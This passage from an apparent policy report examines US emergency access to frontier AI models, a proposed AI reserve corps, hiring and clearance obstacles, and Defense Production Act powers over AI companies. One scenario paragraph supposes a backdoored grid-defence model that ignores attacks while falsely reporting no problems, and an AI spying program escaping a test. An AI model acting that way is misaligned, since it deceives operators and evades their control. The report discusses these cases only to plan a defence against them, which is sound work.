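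There is a reasonable case for keeping some of it secret. Publishing the cyber tests would show attackers what worries the government, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But those arguments do not apply to the basic procedure, such as who reviews a model, how the government protects it and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. A hospital, for example, cannot prepare to use early access if it does not know how to apply for it.

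Soghoian raised a more specific concern about the cryptography discoveries. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks codes, so it may sometimes benefit from keeping a weakness secret. The government has a process for weighing disclosure against secrecy, but Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical attacks on encryption. Soghoian also understands that outside experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them, which makes it hard for those experts to correct the public record.

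The best argument for the NSA's role is that it has the necessary skills. VandeHei wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency able to test top models thoroughly and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework. The two positions could be reconciled if the NSA did the technical work and a civilian official decided what to publish and which hospitals or banks get help.

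### Favouring large companies

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The trusted partners could also gain a commercial advantage, since they may get to use a powerful model before their competitors do.

The framework also appears to leave out models with public weights, and companies that make them disagree about whether this helps or harms them. They avoid a review that could take a month, but they may lose customers to reviewed models. The omission is probably a mistake for emergencies. A model with public weights can run on any cloud or inside an isolated network without its developer's help, so officials should know beforehand which ones are good enough to use.

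The government has some reason to begin with large developers, because they have the strongest models and the most staff to support them. It would be harder to justify choosing only large companies as trusted partners. The community banks and rural hospitals named in the order often cannot hire their own security experts, as a big bank usually can. Reserving some partner places for these smaller organisations and giving them technical help would answer part of the complaint and protect those that need it most.

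### When voluntary access becomes compulsory

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* gave a milder warning that the voluntary terms might gradually become part of government contracts and industry security standards.

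When the administration unveiled its industry accord, the vice president argued that it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. WilmerHale concluded that developers keep control over when they release their models.

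That is a fair reading of the order, but its promise about licensing does not stop officials from using other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. VandeHei reported that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back" several models, without explaining how. If that report is right, a developer could reasonably doubt that it is free to refuse.

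Officials could reduce that doubt by publishing what happens when a developer declines a review or an emergency request. They could also promise not to use information from a voluntary preview to restrict a model unless they find a serious and specific danger. The exception is necessary because the government cannot ignore a model that is about to cause great harm. Without such a promise, developers have a reason to show officials less, and in the cryptography case the government depended on developers to report what their unreleased models had found.

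## Calling AI experts into government at short notice

The response to the invented cyberattack needed 40 outside engineers as well as a model and chips. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) concluded that the US government could not bring in such people within days or weeks, because hiring usually takes three to six months and vetting often takes longer. Its most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of vetted outside experts who have agreed in advance to serve when called. No such corps for AI appears to exist yet.

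Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI studied the hiring laws and interviewed people in government, companies, universities and non-profits. This is a good way to find out what the law allows, but a weaker guide to how fast an agency could act in an emergency, because most of the timings come from ordinary hiring.

### The skills a crisis would demand

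The study describes seven possible crises. In one, power companies use an AI model to defend the electricity grid, and the model starts ignoring certain attacks while reporting no problems. Operators suspect that a hostile state planted a hidden trigger in the model, but they cannot be sure that switching it off is safer than leaving it on. Outside experts would look for the trigger and give the operators a secure way to override the model. Other scenarios include thieves publishing the weights of a model that is good at biological design, and an American spying program escaping from a test.

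O'Brien and colleagues sort the necessary skills into eight groups.

| Group | Typical work in a crisis |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model behaves as it does and bringing it under control |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Testing what a model can do and tracing harmful output to its cause |
| Multi-agent safety | Stopping AI agents from colluding or amplifying each other's errors |
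| Engineering and hardware | Tracking computing use, restoring an earlier version, shutting a model down |
| Adversarial defence | Removing hidden triggers and protecting model weights |
| Application security | Blocking malicious instructions and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Data forensics | Finding corrupted training data and where it came from |
| Safety governance | Checking a model's security against official standards |

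The list best fits a crisis in which an AI system has failed or someone has turned it against its owners. It fits the attack on hospitals less well, because there the government wants to use a model as a tool. That work also requires people who can run many copies of a model at once, and people who know the hospitals' software. The authors expect AI experts to join mixed teams with cybersecurity specialists and others, so the gap is easy to fill, but a recruiter who worked only from this list would miss some of the most useful people.

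Most of the experts work outside government, including hundreds of safety and security researchers at frontier developers. Staff of federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest to borrow, because many already have clearances and their employers have government contracts. Academics are less likely to own shares in AI companies but are less used to urgent work.

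### Three ways to bring them in

The study examines three routes that let an agency skip the ordinary competition for federal jobs.

| Route | Who can serve | Usual time | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Agency and employer agree on a split | Excludes for-profit companies |
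| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | Possibly short, but internal reviews cause delay | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the expert waives pay | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Usually anyone | Weeks or months | Agency, on the federal pay scale | Varies; one exception allows only 60 days a year |

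None of the three routes would work well if officials started on the day of the attack. The loan route excludes Anthropic, Google and other companies that employ much of the talent. An agency can appoint company engineers as experts, but its lawyers must first check that the engineers would not duplicate its own staff's work, which is awkward if the agency needs more people to do that same work.

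Schedule A looks the most promising for an improvised response. One of its exceptions lets agencies hire for any "critical hiring need" for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. The authors think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. That would be fast enough for the hospital repairs if the engineers did not also need security clearances.

### Clearances, citizenship and drugs

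A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators have to interview the applicant's family, friends, colleagues and neighbours. This higher clearance costs the agency more than $5,000 per person. Even people who already have a clearance can wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.

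The invented example allowed 60 days for recruiting and vetting, and the repairs ended around day 76. If all 40 engineers needed Top Secret clearance and the process took six months, the repairs would end around day 196. Interim clearances can save several months. One expert the authors interviewed said the Pentagon had begun issuing them in days or weeks, but another said some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

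Only US citizens can get a security clearance, though there are ways to give others limited access. This excludes much of the field, since 59 per cent of people who earned AI-related doctorates at American institutions in 2022 were not citizens. O'Brien and colleagues leave this problem to later research. They advise clearing reservists at Secret or Top Secret level because nobody can predict what a crisis will involve.

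That advice is sensible for part of the corps but too strict to apply to the whole. Most of the hospital repairs would not need to be fully classified, so they could be done by a second group of reservists who have passed a thorough background check but have no clearance. The government could assemble this group much sooner, and could include non-citizens if the law and the agency allowed it.

Drug rules also exclude some experts, because agencies often reject applicants who have used illegal drugs in the past 365 days, including marijuana that was legal in the applicant's state. The national guidelines do not specify a period, so agencies apply different ones, and some tolerate almost no past use. One proposal is to shorten the period or grant more waivers to people with critical skills. Congress has barred agencies from granting security clearances to addicts and current unlawful drug users,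 so either change would help only people who have stopped.

### Pay and company shares

The top rate for appointed experts is about $163,000 a year, or roughly $630 per working day. Mahmood cites figures showing that the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns over $500,000 a year, and a few top researchers earn tens of millions. This pay gap is a serious obstacle to permanent hiring but matters much less in a short emergency. If 40 engineers on $500,000 each served for the 13 days of the hospital trial and repairs, making up their lost pay would cost about $674,000, or about 2.5% of the $27 million for the chips.

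Employers could keep paying the experts who are called into government. Federal employees normally cannot accept outside pay for government work, but the rule exempts special government employees, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They can draw their normal company salary on the same days as government pay.

Shares are harder to deal with. Technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, promises to deliver shares over several years. The government's ethics office considers these a possible conflict of interest from the day the employee receives them, before any shares arrive. It is a crime for federal employees, including special government employees, to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. Few people would sell their holdings for two weeks' service.

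The seriousness of the conflict depends on the task. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's scheduling software probably has no predictable effect on Google's share price. Choosing which company's model the government will use for the repairs might have one, as might investigating whether a model caused the crisis. Agencies can waive the rule in some cases, but they usually decide one case at a time, which is slow when 40 people arrive at once.

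### Six recommendations

O'Brien and colleagues would have the government do the following.

1. List the AI security experts it already employs, with their skills and clearances.
2. Create a National AI Reserve Corps.
3. Make more use of contracts, including ones signed in advance.
4. Create a new hiring authority for AI security experts, or open the existing loan scheme to companies.
5. Speed up clearances and make the rules on past drug use more consistent.
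6. Train and recruit hiring staff who can judge AI skills.

The authors think only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. A permanent programme office would choose members for their skills, get them cleared before any crisis, and decide with other agencies where to send them. Members would keep their normal jobs until called. They would then serve as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The office would run joint exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many members already attend. Former officials told the authors that civilian reserves easily fall into confusion because members have never worked together and do not know who is in charge.

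The study compares four possible hosts for the programme. The White House has prestige but little experience of running operations, and a new president might close the programme. The Department of Energy has many scientists, but emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security responds to emergencies, but several researchers at frontier developers said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of CAISI, has expertise in the field but few staff to spare. To avoid the recruiting problem, the Department of Energy or CAISI could recruit the members and lend them to Homeland Security when a crisis begins.

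Ideally, Congress would create the corps by law, because it can set higher pay and provide funding. The executive branch could start sooner by using Schedule A. The proposal does not specify a size for the corps. If only a third of members could come when called, a corps of 120 would supply the 40 engineers. Clearing all 120 would cost a little over $600,000, which would not be the main expense.

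### Contracts that cost little until activated

Under a zero-hour contract, experts are on retainer and bill only for the hours they work. The government can clear them and issue their badges in advance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency similarly agrees contracts for disaster supplies and services beforehand and calls on them when a storm hits.

Another option, the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, sets the terms without fixing how much the government will buy. Several companies can hold one and compete for each order. But experts told the authors that even an order under an existing contract takes weeks, and sometimes one to two months. In the hospital example, that delay would use up most of the time the advance contract was meant to save. To avoid this, officials would need to agree a one-page emergency order with each company beforehand and test how quickly they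 could issue it.

Some existing contracts also let an agency redirect the contractor's staff to urgent work. These staff already have clearances and computer accounts, so finding out which contracts allow this would be an easy first step. Contracts may also suit engineers with large shareholdings, because the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally do not apply to contractors.

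Contractors may advise and carry out repairs, but they may not direct federal staff or make decisions that belong to the government. An agency therefore needs some experts of its own who can tell whether the advice is good.

### One engineer's path into service

Suppose the corps existed and an American engineer at a frontier developer, skilled at using AI to find software flaws, volunteered in January 2027. The programme office would test the engineer's skills, and ethics lawyers would review the engineer's shares and outside work. The agency would then appoint the engineer as an expert with no regular hours and begin the clearance.

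If hiring took three to six months and a Top Secret clearance another six to twelve, the engineer would be ready between October 2027 and July 2028. During this time the engineer would still work for the developer. The agency would issue a badge, a laptop and accounts, and invite the engineer to the exercises. Issuing these normally takes a few weeks, and someone would have to keep the accounts working between exercises.

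When the attack came, the lawyers would check for conflicts again, because they would now know which companies it involved. They might keep the engineer out of certain decisions or grant a waiver. The employer might also deliver promised shares early so that the engineer could sell them. The engineer would then work with the team on the three-day trial and ten days of repairs, using a tenth of the year's 130 days.

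After returning to the developer, the engineer could never represent it before the government on the specific matter they had worked on during their service. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read this rule cautiously and tell returning staff not to work on the same matter at all. A developer that took the same view might hesitate to lend the government its best people, since a few days of service could keep them off an important project for years.

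### The Tech Force and other existing programmes

The largest current effort to recruit technologists is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025. It places early-career staff in agencies for about two years. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people, compared with the roughly 250 hired in a year under President Biden's AI Talent Surge, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

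The programme drew over 35,000 enquiries in its first month, but hiring was slow. Officials had hoped to fill the first group by the end of March. In May the programme had made 180 to 200 hires and only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. At the June-to-November pace, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027.

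These figures are the best available evidence for O'Brien and colleagues' argument. The programme had central recruiting, political support and a large pool of applicants, yet in May about 19 in 20 of its hires were still waiting to start. An energy department official blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, a director at the General Services Administration, said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult.

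The Tech Force could still help in an emergency. Its members already have accounts and know their agencies, so they could connect outside engineers to government systems. But most of them are early in their careers and may never have worked on a frontier model. The Pentagon has its own recruiting effort under the programme, described in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026).

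Mahmood proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve in March 2026, using the same 130-day status as the AI corps. Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million to pay members and get them security clearances. At $630 a day plus $5,000 per clearance, that would cover more than 1,100 people serving their full 130 days once. The Secretary of Defense could begin a smaller version without Congress. Neither Congress nor the Secretary appears to have acted on the idea.

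The armed forces have moved faster, but on a much smaller scale. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a part-time reserve unit. It added three more executives in June 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). The Navy is recruiting for a similar unit (Ceder, 2026, *Navy to commission tech leaders as officers for Navy Innovation Unit*).

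Seven executives are too few to repair the software of thousands of hospitals, but they might help the government get a quick answer from a company, since a chief technology officer can reassign engineers whom a government recruiter would spend months trying to hire. That is a reason to have such contacts, but it also shows how much influence these officers have in both government and their companies.

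The Defense Production Act also allows the president to train a reserve of executives from private life for senior government posts in a defence emergency, an idea that dates from the 1950s. O'Brien and colleagues consider the act's hiring powers less relevant to short-term AI work for now. There is no public count of the reserve's current members and no sign of an AI unit. An executive reserve could supply someone to lead the response, but not the engineers.

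| Programme | Members | Commitment | Numbers and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists | About two years, full-time | About 500 at work; goal of 1,000 |
| Tech Force Reserve | Private-sector technologists | Up to 130 days a year | Proposed |
| Army's Detachment 201 | Technology executives | Part-time | Seven commissioned in two groups |
| Executive reserve | Executives from private life | Training, then service in an emergency | Legally possible; no public count |
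| National AI Reserve Corps | AI security experts | Up to 130 days a year | Proposed |

### When employers need the same people

A large cyberattack would hit AI developers, cloud companies, banks and hospitals, and they would all want their security engineers working for them. Under the existing loan scheme, an employer can end a loan at any time. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times.

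Job protection, one of the proposed remedies, has long covered military reservists, and in 2022 Congress extended it to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's part-time disaster workers. It stops an employer from punishing someone who serves, but it does not give the employer a replacement. Tax incentives, modest payments and public recognition for employers have also been proposed, but they seem unlikely to persuade a company to release staff while its own network is under attack.

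Recruiting more people than the government needs is a better protection, especially if no single employer supplies more than, say, a tenth of them. The government should also sometimes contract for experts' help while they stay with their employers. A developer's engineers, for example, can fix a fault in its model much faster with their own tools than from a government office.

### Favouring an employer and carrying secrets

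An engineer who expects to return to OpenAI in two weeks has a reason to favor OpenAI's products. The study argues that this risk of bias is smaller in a crisis because the work is short and mostly technical. It suggests keeping temporary staff out of policy decisions, telling Congress whenever an agency uses a new authority to borrow company staff, and using information barriers to keep people from seeing files that would create a conflict of interest.

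The government has used some ways of bringing in outside experts for years. Agencies had about 2,000 special government employees a year between 2005 and 2014, not counting members of advisory boards. The Pentagon has had legal authority to exchange staff with companies since the defence act for fiscal 2017. O'Brien and colleagues take that programme's survival as evidence that the government can bring in company staff while following ethics rules, but they say researchers still need to study how. The programme's survival shows that the exchange is workable, but it doesn't show that nobody favoured an employer.

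Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, reported that ethics watchdogs wanted to know how the Army would handle the company ties of Detachment 201's officers. The Army could reassure the watchdogs by publishing what each officer works on and which decisions each must avoid. An AI corps should do the same from the start, and permanent staff should make any choice between competing models.

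Trade secrets are harder to contain. If a Google engineer spent ten days repairing code with Anthropic's model, the engineer would learn its strengths and weaknesses. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to reveal trade secrets they learn on duty, and contracts can impose similar duties on contractors. But an information barrier controls access to documents better than it controls the use of what people remember, and nobody could easily prove that a later improvement to Google's model came from those ten days.

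Assigning engineers to their own employers' models would avoid much of this problem. But they then couldn't compare models, which the team might need to do if one model kept missing the same kind of flaw. CAISI's permanent staff could make those comparisons and tell each team only what it needed to know. No agency appears to have tried this during an AI emergency, so an exercise with engineers from at least two rival developers would be a good place to start.

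## What the Defense Production Act can order from AI companies

The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government can almost certainly use it to get priority over other customers for chips, computing time or an AI model that a company already sells. It is much less clear whether the Act lets the government make a developer drop its usage terms or retrain a model, and no court has ruled on either. Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

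### The powers that remain

Congress wrote the Act for the Korean War, in seven titles. In 1953 it let four lapse, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. An official who needs 20,000 chips can still order a cloud company to run the government's work on them, but can no longer use the Act to seize them.

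Of the surviving titles, Title I covers rated orders and the allocation of scarce goods and services. Title III covers purchases and loans that expand supply. Title VII covers demands for information and voluntary agreements, under which competing firms may cooperate with some protection from antitrust law.

All of these powers depend on a very broad definition of national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the definition includes military and energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The hypothetical cyberattack on hospitals and power companies would almost certainly qualify, even if nobody knew who was behind it.

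| Power | Who uses it | Finding needed | Penalty | Protection for the company | Grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order | President, through departments | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | For wilful refusal, up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | No damages for delays caused by complying | The company does not supply the item, or the buyer will not meet its usual terms, among others |
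| Allocation | President, through departments | The same, plus a finding of scarcity for controls on the civilian market | The same | The same | Mainly a challenge in court |
| Purchases and loans | President and, for some tools, department heads | Industry cannot meet a defence need in time without help | None for declining | Ordinary contract terms | The company can turn down the deal |
| Information demand | President, through departments | The information is needed to administer or enforce the Act | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Officials must usually keep the information confidential | The demand goes beyond the Act's purposes |
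| Voluntary agreement | President, through a sponsoring department | Conditions may threaten national defence | None for declining | A defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims | The company need not join |

The fine would mean little to a company that rents out billions of dollars' worth of chips. For comparison, the AI kill-switch bill in the House would set a penalty of $20 million a day. Executives would probably worry more about the possible prison term. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

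### Rated orders and allocation

A department creates a rated order by attaching a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract. The company must fill the order ahead of its unrated business, and it passes the rating on to suppliers whose parts or services it needs. The Commerce Department runs this system for most industrial goods and services and has authorised other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, to place rated orders.

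Departments routinely use this part of the Act to claim priority for defence purchases, including software and IT services, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers this authority well established. The analysis was published the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if it is capable of fulfilling it. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. The government used this allocation power in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has barely used the power since, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, cited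 by Rozenshtein.

An allocation order might require the biggest cloud companies to set aside a small share of their chips. The five largest owners of AI compute have roughly 12 million H100-equivalents between them, so 0.2 per cent from each would give the government about 24,000. The share would have to be a little larger because some of those chips are abroad, but no company would lose much. A single rated order might instead take all 20,000 from one supplier.

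Before using Title I of the Act to obtain AI chips or computing time, the president might have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for using Title I in general, but the Act's wording attaches it to controls on the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. If the requirement is limited to such controls, a single order for 20,000 chips would not need the finding, but an industry-wide set-aside probably would. Lawyers could also dispute whether computing time counts as a "material".

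### From chips to changes in a model

The government's legal position weakens as its demand moves away from something the company already sells.

| Demand | State of the law |
|---|---|
| New chips from an American seller | Priority is well established |
| Time on a cloud company's installed chips | Priority is well established; allocation across the industry is untested |
| A model on the developer's usual terms | Priority is well established |
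| The same model without some of its usage terms | Disputed, with no court ruling |
| An unreleased model, or a copy of the weights | Depends on whether the developer already supplies it to anyone |
| A retrained model | Disputed, and the hardest for the government to defend |

Even the well-established power to prioritize government orders has practical limits. A rated order could put the government ahead of Nvidia's other American customers, but it could not bind the factories in Taiwan that make many of the most advanced chips. New chips also take weeks or months to install, so an order for computing time on existing chips would be far more useful in a short emergency.

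The legal argument is most evenly balanced on usage terms. The government could argue that a model without the developer's restrictions is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. The developer could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Both grounds help the developer, but the department can still direct it to accept the order.

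The government could also try to avoid the regulation by using allocation, because the Act lets the president attach conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favours the government, but he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who believes neither side has "a slam dunk". The developer's past conduct would probably matter a lot. A company that has applied the same restrictions to every customer can plausibly call them part of the product, an argument that is harder to make if it has waived them for a favoured client.

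The same reasoning applies to special versions of a model. A hospital repair team might want one of the models with reduced safeguards that CAISI tests. The government could argue that the developer already supplies it, and the developer could answer that it does so only for testing. A clause in the testing agreement would settle this much faster than a lawsuit.

Retraining is the most extreme demand. The Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, and federal emergency officials have taken the view that the government can make a company accept contracts for things it does not normally produce. Baker argues that if Congress wanted the Act to reach that far, it should have said so clearly. Courts have recently been sceptical of sweeping powers drawn from ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that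 basis.

The closest precedent Rozenshtein finds is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government such authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants powers to compel. A judge might still hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its own design, and forcing a company to retrain a model could also raise constitutional questions about compelled speech.

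Many emergency requests would fall between these cases. A developer might be able to raise a usage limit or switch off a separate filter in an hour, without changing the model's weights. That looks more like adjusting a service than building a new one, though a developer that considers the filter essential would disagree. An order also cannot guarantee good work, because it binds the company, and the company's engineers can still resign or do the minimum.

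### An order for 20,000 chips

The timetable below assumes that the government uses rated orders to get the 20,000 chips and the model in the invented example. It also assumes that the Act is in force, money is available, and the two companies' usual terms are acceptable. We assume the Department of Homeland Security needs two days to prepare the orders and the companies answer within one day. The other durations come from the original example.

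| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Agencies agree that Homeland Security will lead |
| 3–5 | The department issues one order to the cloud company and another to the model's developer |
| 5–6 | The companies check the orders and accept them |
| 6–20 | Engineers connect the model to the affected code, and the cloud company starts moving customers |
| 20–23 | The team tries the procedure at one hospital, on a few hundred chips |
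| 23–33 | All 20,000 chips work on the repairs |
| 33 | The cloud company starts returning the chips to its customers |

With the Act, the repairs would end on day 33, compared with day 58 for the improvised response. Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing 28 days of legal work and negotiation with three days of paperwork. With a priority access contract, the repairs would end on day 16, because the supplier would already have planned whose work to stop. If the outside engineers needed full vetting first, the repairs would end on day 76 with or without the Act.

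Three things could delay the order. A company that cannot meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. An ordinary rated order also does not displace rated orders the company has already accepted, which could include many from the Pentagon. The department would also need staff who know the procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA used the Act extensively during the pandemic and later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage it.

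The order would not specify which customers should lose access to chips. The cloud company might protect its largest clients and take chips from smaller ones, including some that hospitals rely on. Homeland Security should therefore attach a list of services that must keep their access. It could prepare this list only if it already knew who used the chips.

Displaced customers would have little legal recourse. The Act protects a company from liability for damages resulting directly or indirectly from complying with an order. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late while military work for the Vietnam War took priority. The court accepted that even informal government requests could excuse the delay. But the protection does not oblige the government to pay anyone's costs. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the Act did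 not entitle the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange to government reimbursement for their settlement with veterans.

Under a rated order, the government would pay about $27 million for the chips, half of what the same emergency would cost under the priority contract, and no yearly fee. This is cheaper for the government only because the displaced customers bear the cost of the interruption.

A company that objected would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. In a ten-day emergency, even a short suspension of the government's order could defeat its purpose, so the government would have good reason to negotiate with a reluctant developer even if it expected to win in court.

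### Purchases, loans and a public cloud

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that can expand the supply of something essential to national defence. Companies can decline these offers. For a purchase commitment or subsidy, the president must personally determine that the legal conditions are met, and spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage, and presidents of both parties have done so.

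One proposal would use the Act to buy chips for a public cloud, meaning data centres that the government provides for researchers and public bodies. Title III is the natural power for this, and a rated order could move the purchase up the seller's queue. The cloud could switch to emergency work without displacing commercial customers.

Money is the main obstacle. The Act authorises $133 million a year, and its fund can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. At the price per chip of Utah's new supercomputer, $133 million would buy roughly 700 chips and $750 million about 4,000. Congress could provide the $3.8 billion for all 20,000 chips, since it gave $10 billion for the Act's use in the pandemic. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, and the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists from that request are chemicals,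 minerals and munitions.

Title III is meant to expand industrial capacity, but buying scarce chips may only take them from other buyers. A commitment to buy the output of a new American factory would fit that purpose better, but it would take years to help. The domestic-source rule also limits Title III incentives to businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom.

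Title III may be more useful for removing security bottlenecks. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat protecting frontier developers as a national security responsibility. Companies may not want to pay alone for buildings that can safely hold model weights, and a loan or purchase commitment made now could start construction before an emergency.

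### The reporting duty for developers

The government has already used the Act on AI developers once, to get information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required them to report on their training of powerful models, safety test results, and model weights. The requirement was taking effect in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

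Biden based the reporting requirement on Title VII, which lets the president demand information necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Supporters could say that a government cannot plan for the defence industry without knowing what its most powerful technology can do. The weakness in this argument is that the reports were a continuing safety measure and not part of any order or purchase under the Act. Republicans called the requirement overreach, and no court appears to have ruled on it before Trump revoked Biden's order.

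Rozenshtein points out that the precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But it does little to settle whether the government can compel work, because a company that must tell the government how it tested a model still decides for itself what to build.

A narrower demand could help officials prepare for an emergency and would be easier to defend. The Commerce Department could ask cloud companies how many chips they have in each large cluster, which customers have agreed to interruptions, and which critical services would need protection. That information would directly help officials write rated orders, and the Act would require them to keep most of it confidential. It would go out of date quickly, so officials would have to ask again every few months.

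### How a voluntary agreement begins

On 11 June 2026, President Trump sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a short memorandum about munitions. In it, Trump found that conditions existed that might pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The war with Iran had strained American munitions stocks, including critical interceptor missiles (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)).

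That wording is the finding the Act requires before the government can organise a voluntary agreement. Missile makers would normally risk an antitrust case if they met to divide up scarce parts or share production plans. An agreement lets them do so under government supervision. The finding is only the start of the process:

1. The president makes the finding, which can be a single sentence.
2. A sponsoring department sets rules and consults the companies, while the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission monitor the meetings.
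3. The Attorney General decides whether the same purpose could reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition, or with no agreement at all.
4. If the Attorney General and the sponsor approve, companies may join. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

An agreement on AI could begin the same way. The munitions finding concerned production capacity and supply chains for weapons, so the president should make a new finding that names threats to computing or critical infrastructure. The broad definition of national defence would make this finding easy to justify. Deciding what the companies may do together would be harder.

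For the attack on hospitals, the agreement might let Anthropic, Google and OpenAI divide the vulnerable software among themselves so that their models would not all search the same code. It might also let cloud companies decide together whose customers should give up computing capacity, and move critical services from one company's data centres to another's. These actions would be legally risky for rivals without antitrust protection. Even with it, they would still have to protect their trade secrets and keep information about the hospitals' unrepaired flaws confidential.

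Setting up a voluntary agreement takes too long to begin during a short emergency. In the pandemic, Trump authorised officials to start work on such agreements in March 2020, and FEMA's agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies took effect in August. The same delay would last more than twice as long as the hospital example. If the government started now, an AI agreement could be ready before it was needed, with separate plans for different kinds of crisis. That would be a better use of the Act than waiting to issue a compulsory order, because the companies would help to write the plans and could practise them.

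### The December deadline

Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that, in September 2026, Trump said the government could already use the Defense Production Act and other national security laws to deal with threats from AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models. Trump was right that the existing powers are broad, but they are best suited to buying and directing what companies already supply. The Act's main provisions were also then less than three months from expiring.

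Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, recently for very short periods. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 moved its expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law then moved it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December, Congress did not appear to have renewed the Act again.

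If the Act expires, the government will lose the power to issue new rated orders, make Title III deals or demand information under it. The government will still be able to form voluntary agreements, because the sections on those agreements and on protection from liability are among the few with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A voluntary agreement on AI would therefore be more dependable than a plan based on rated orders.

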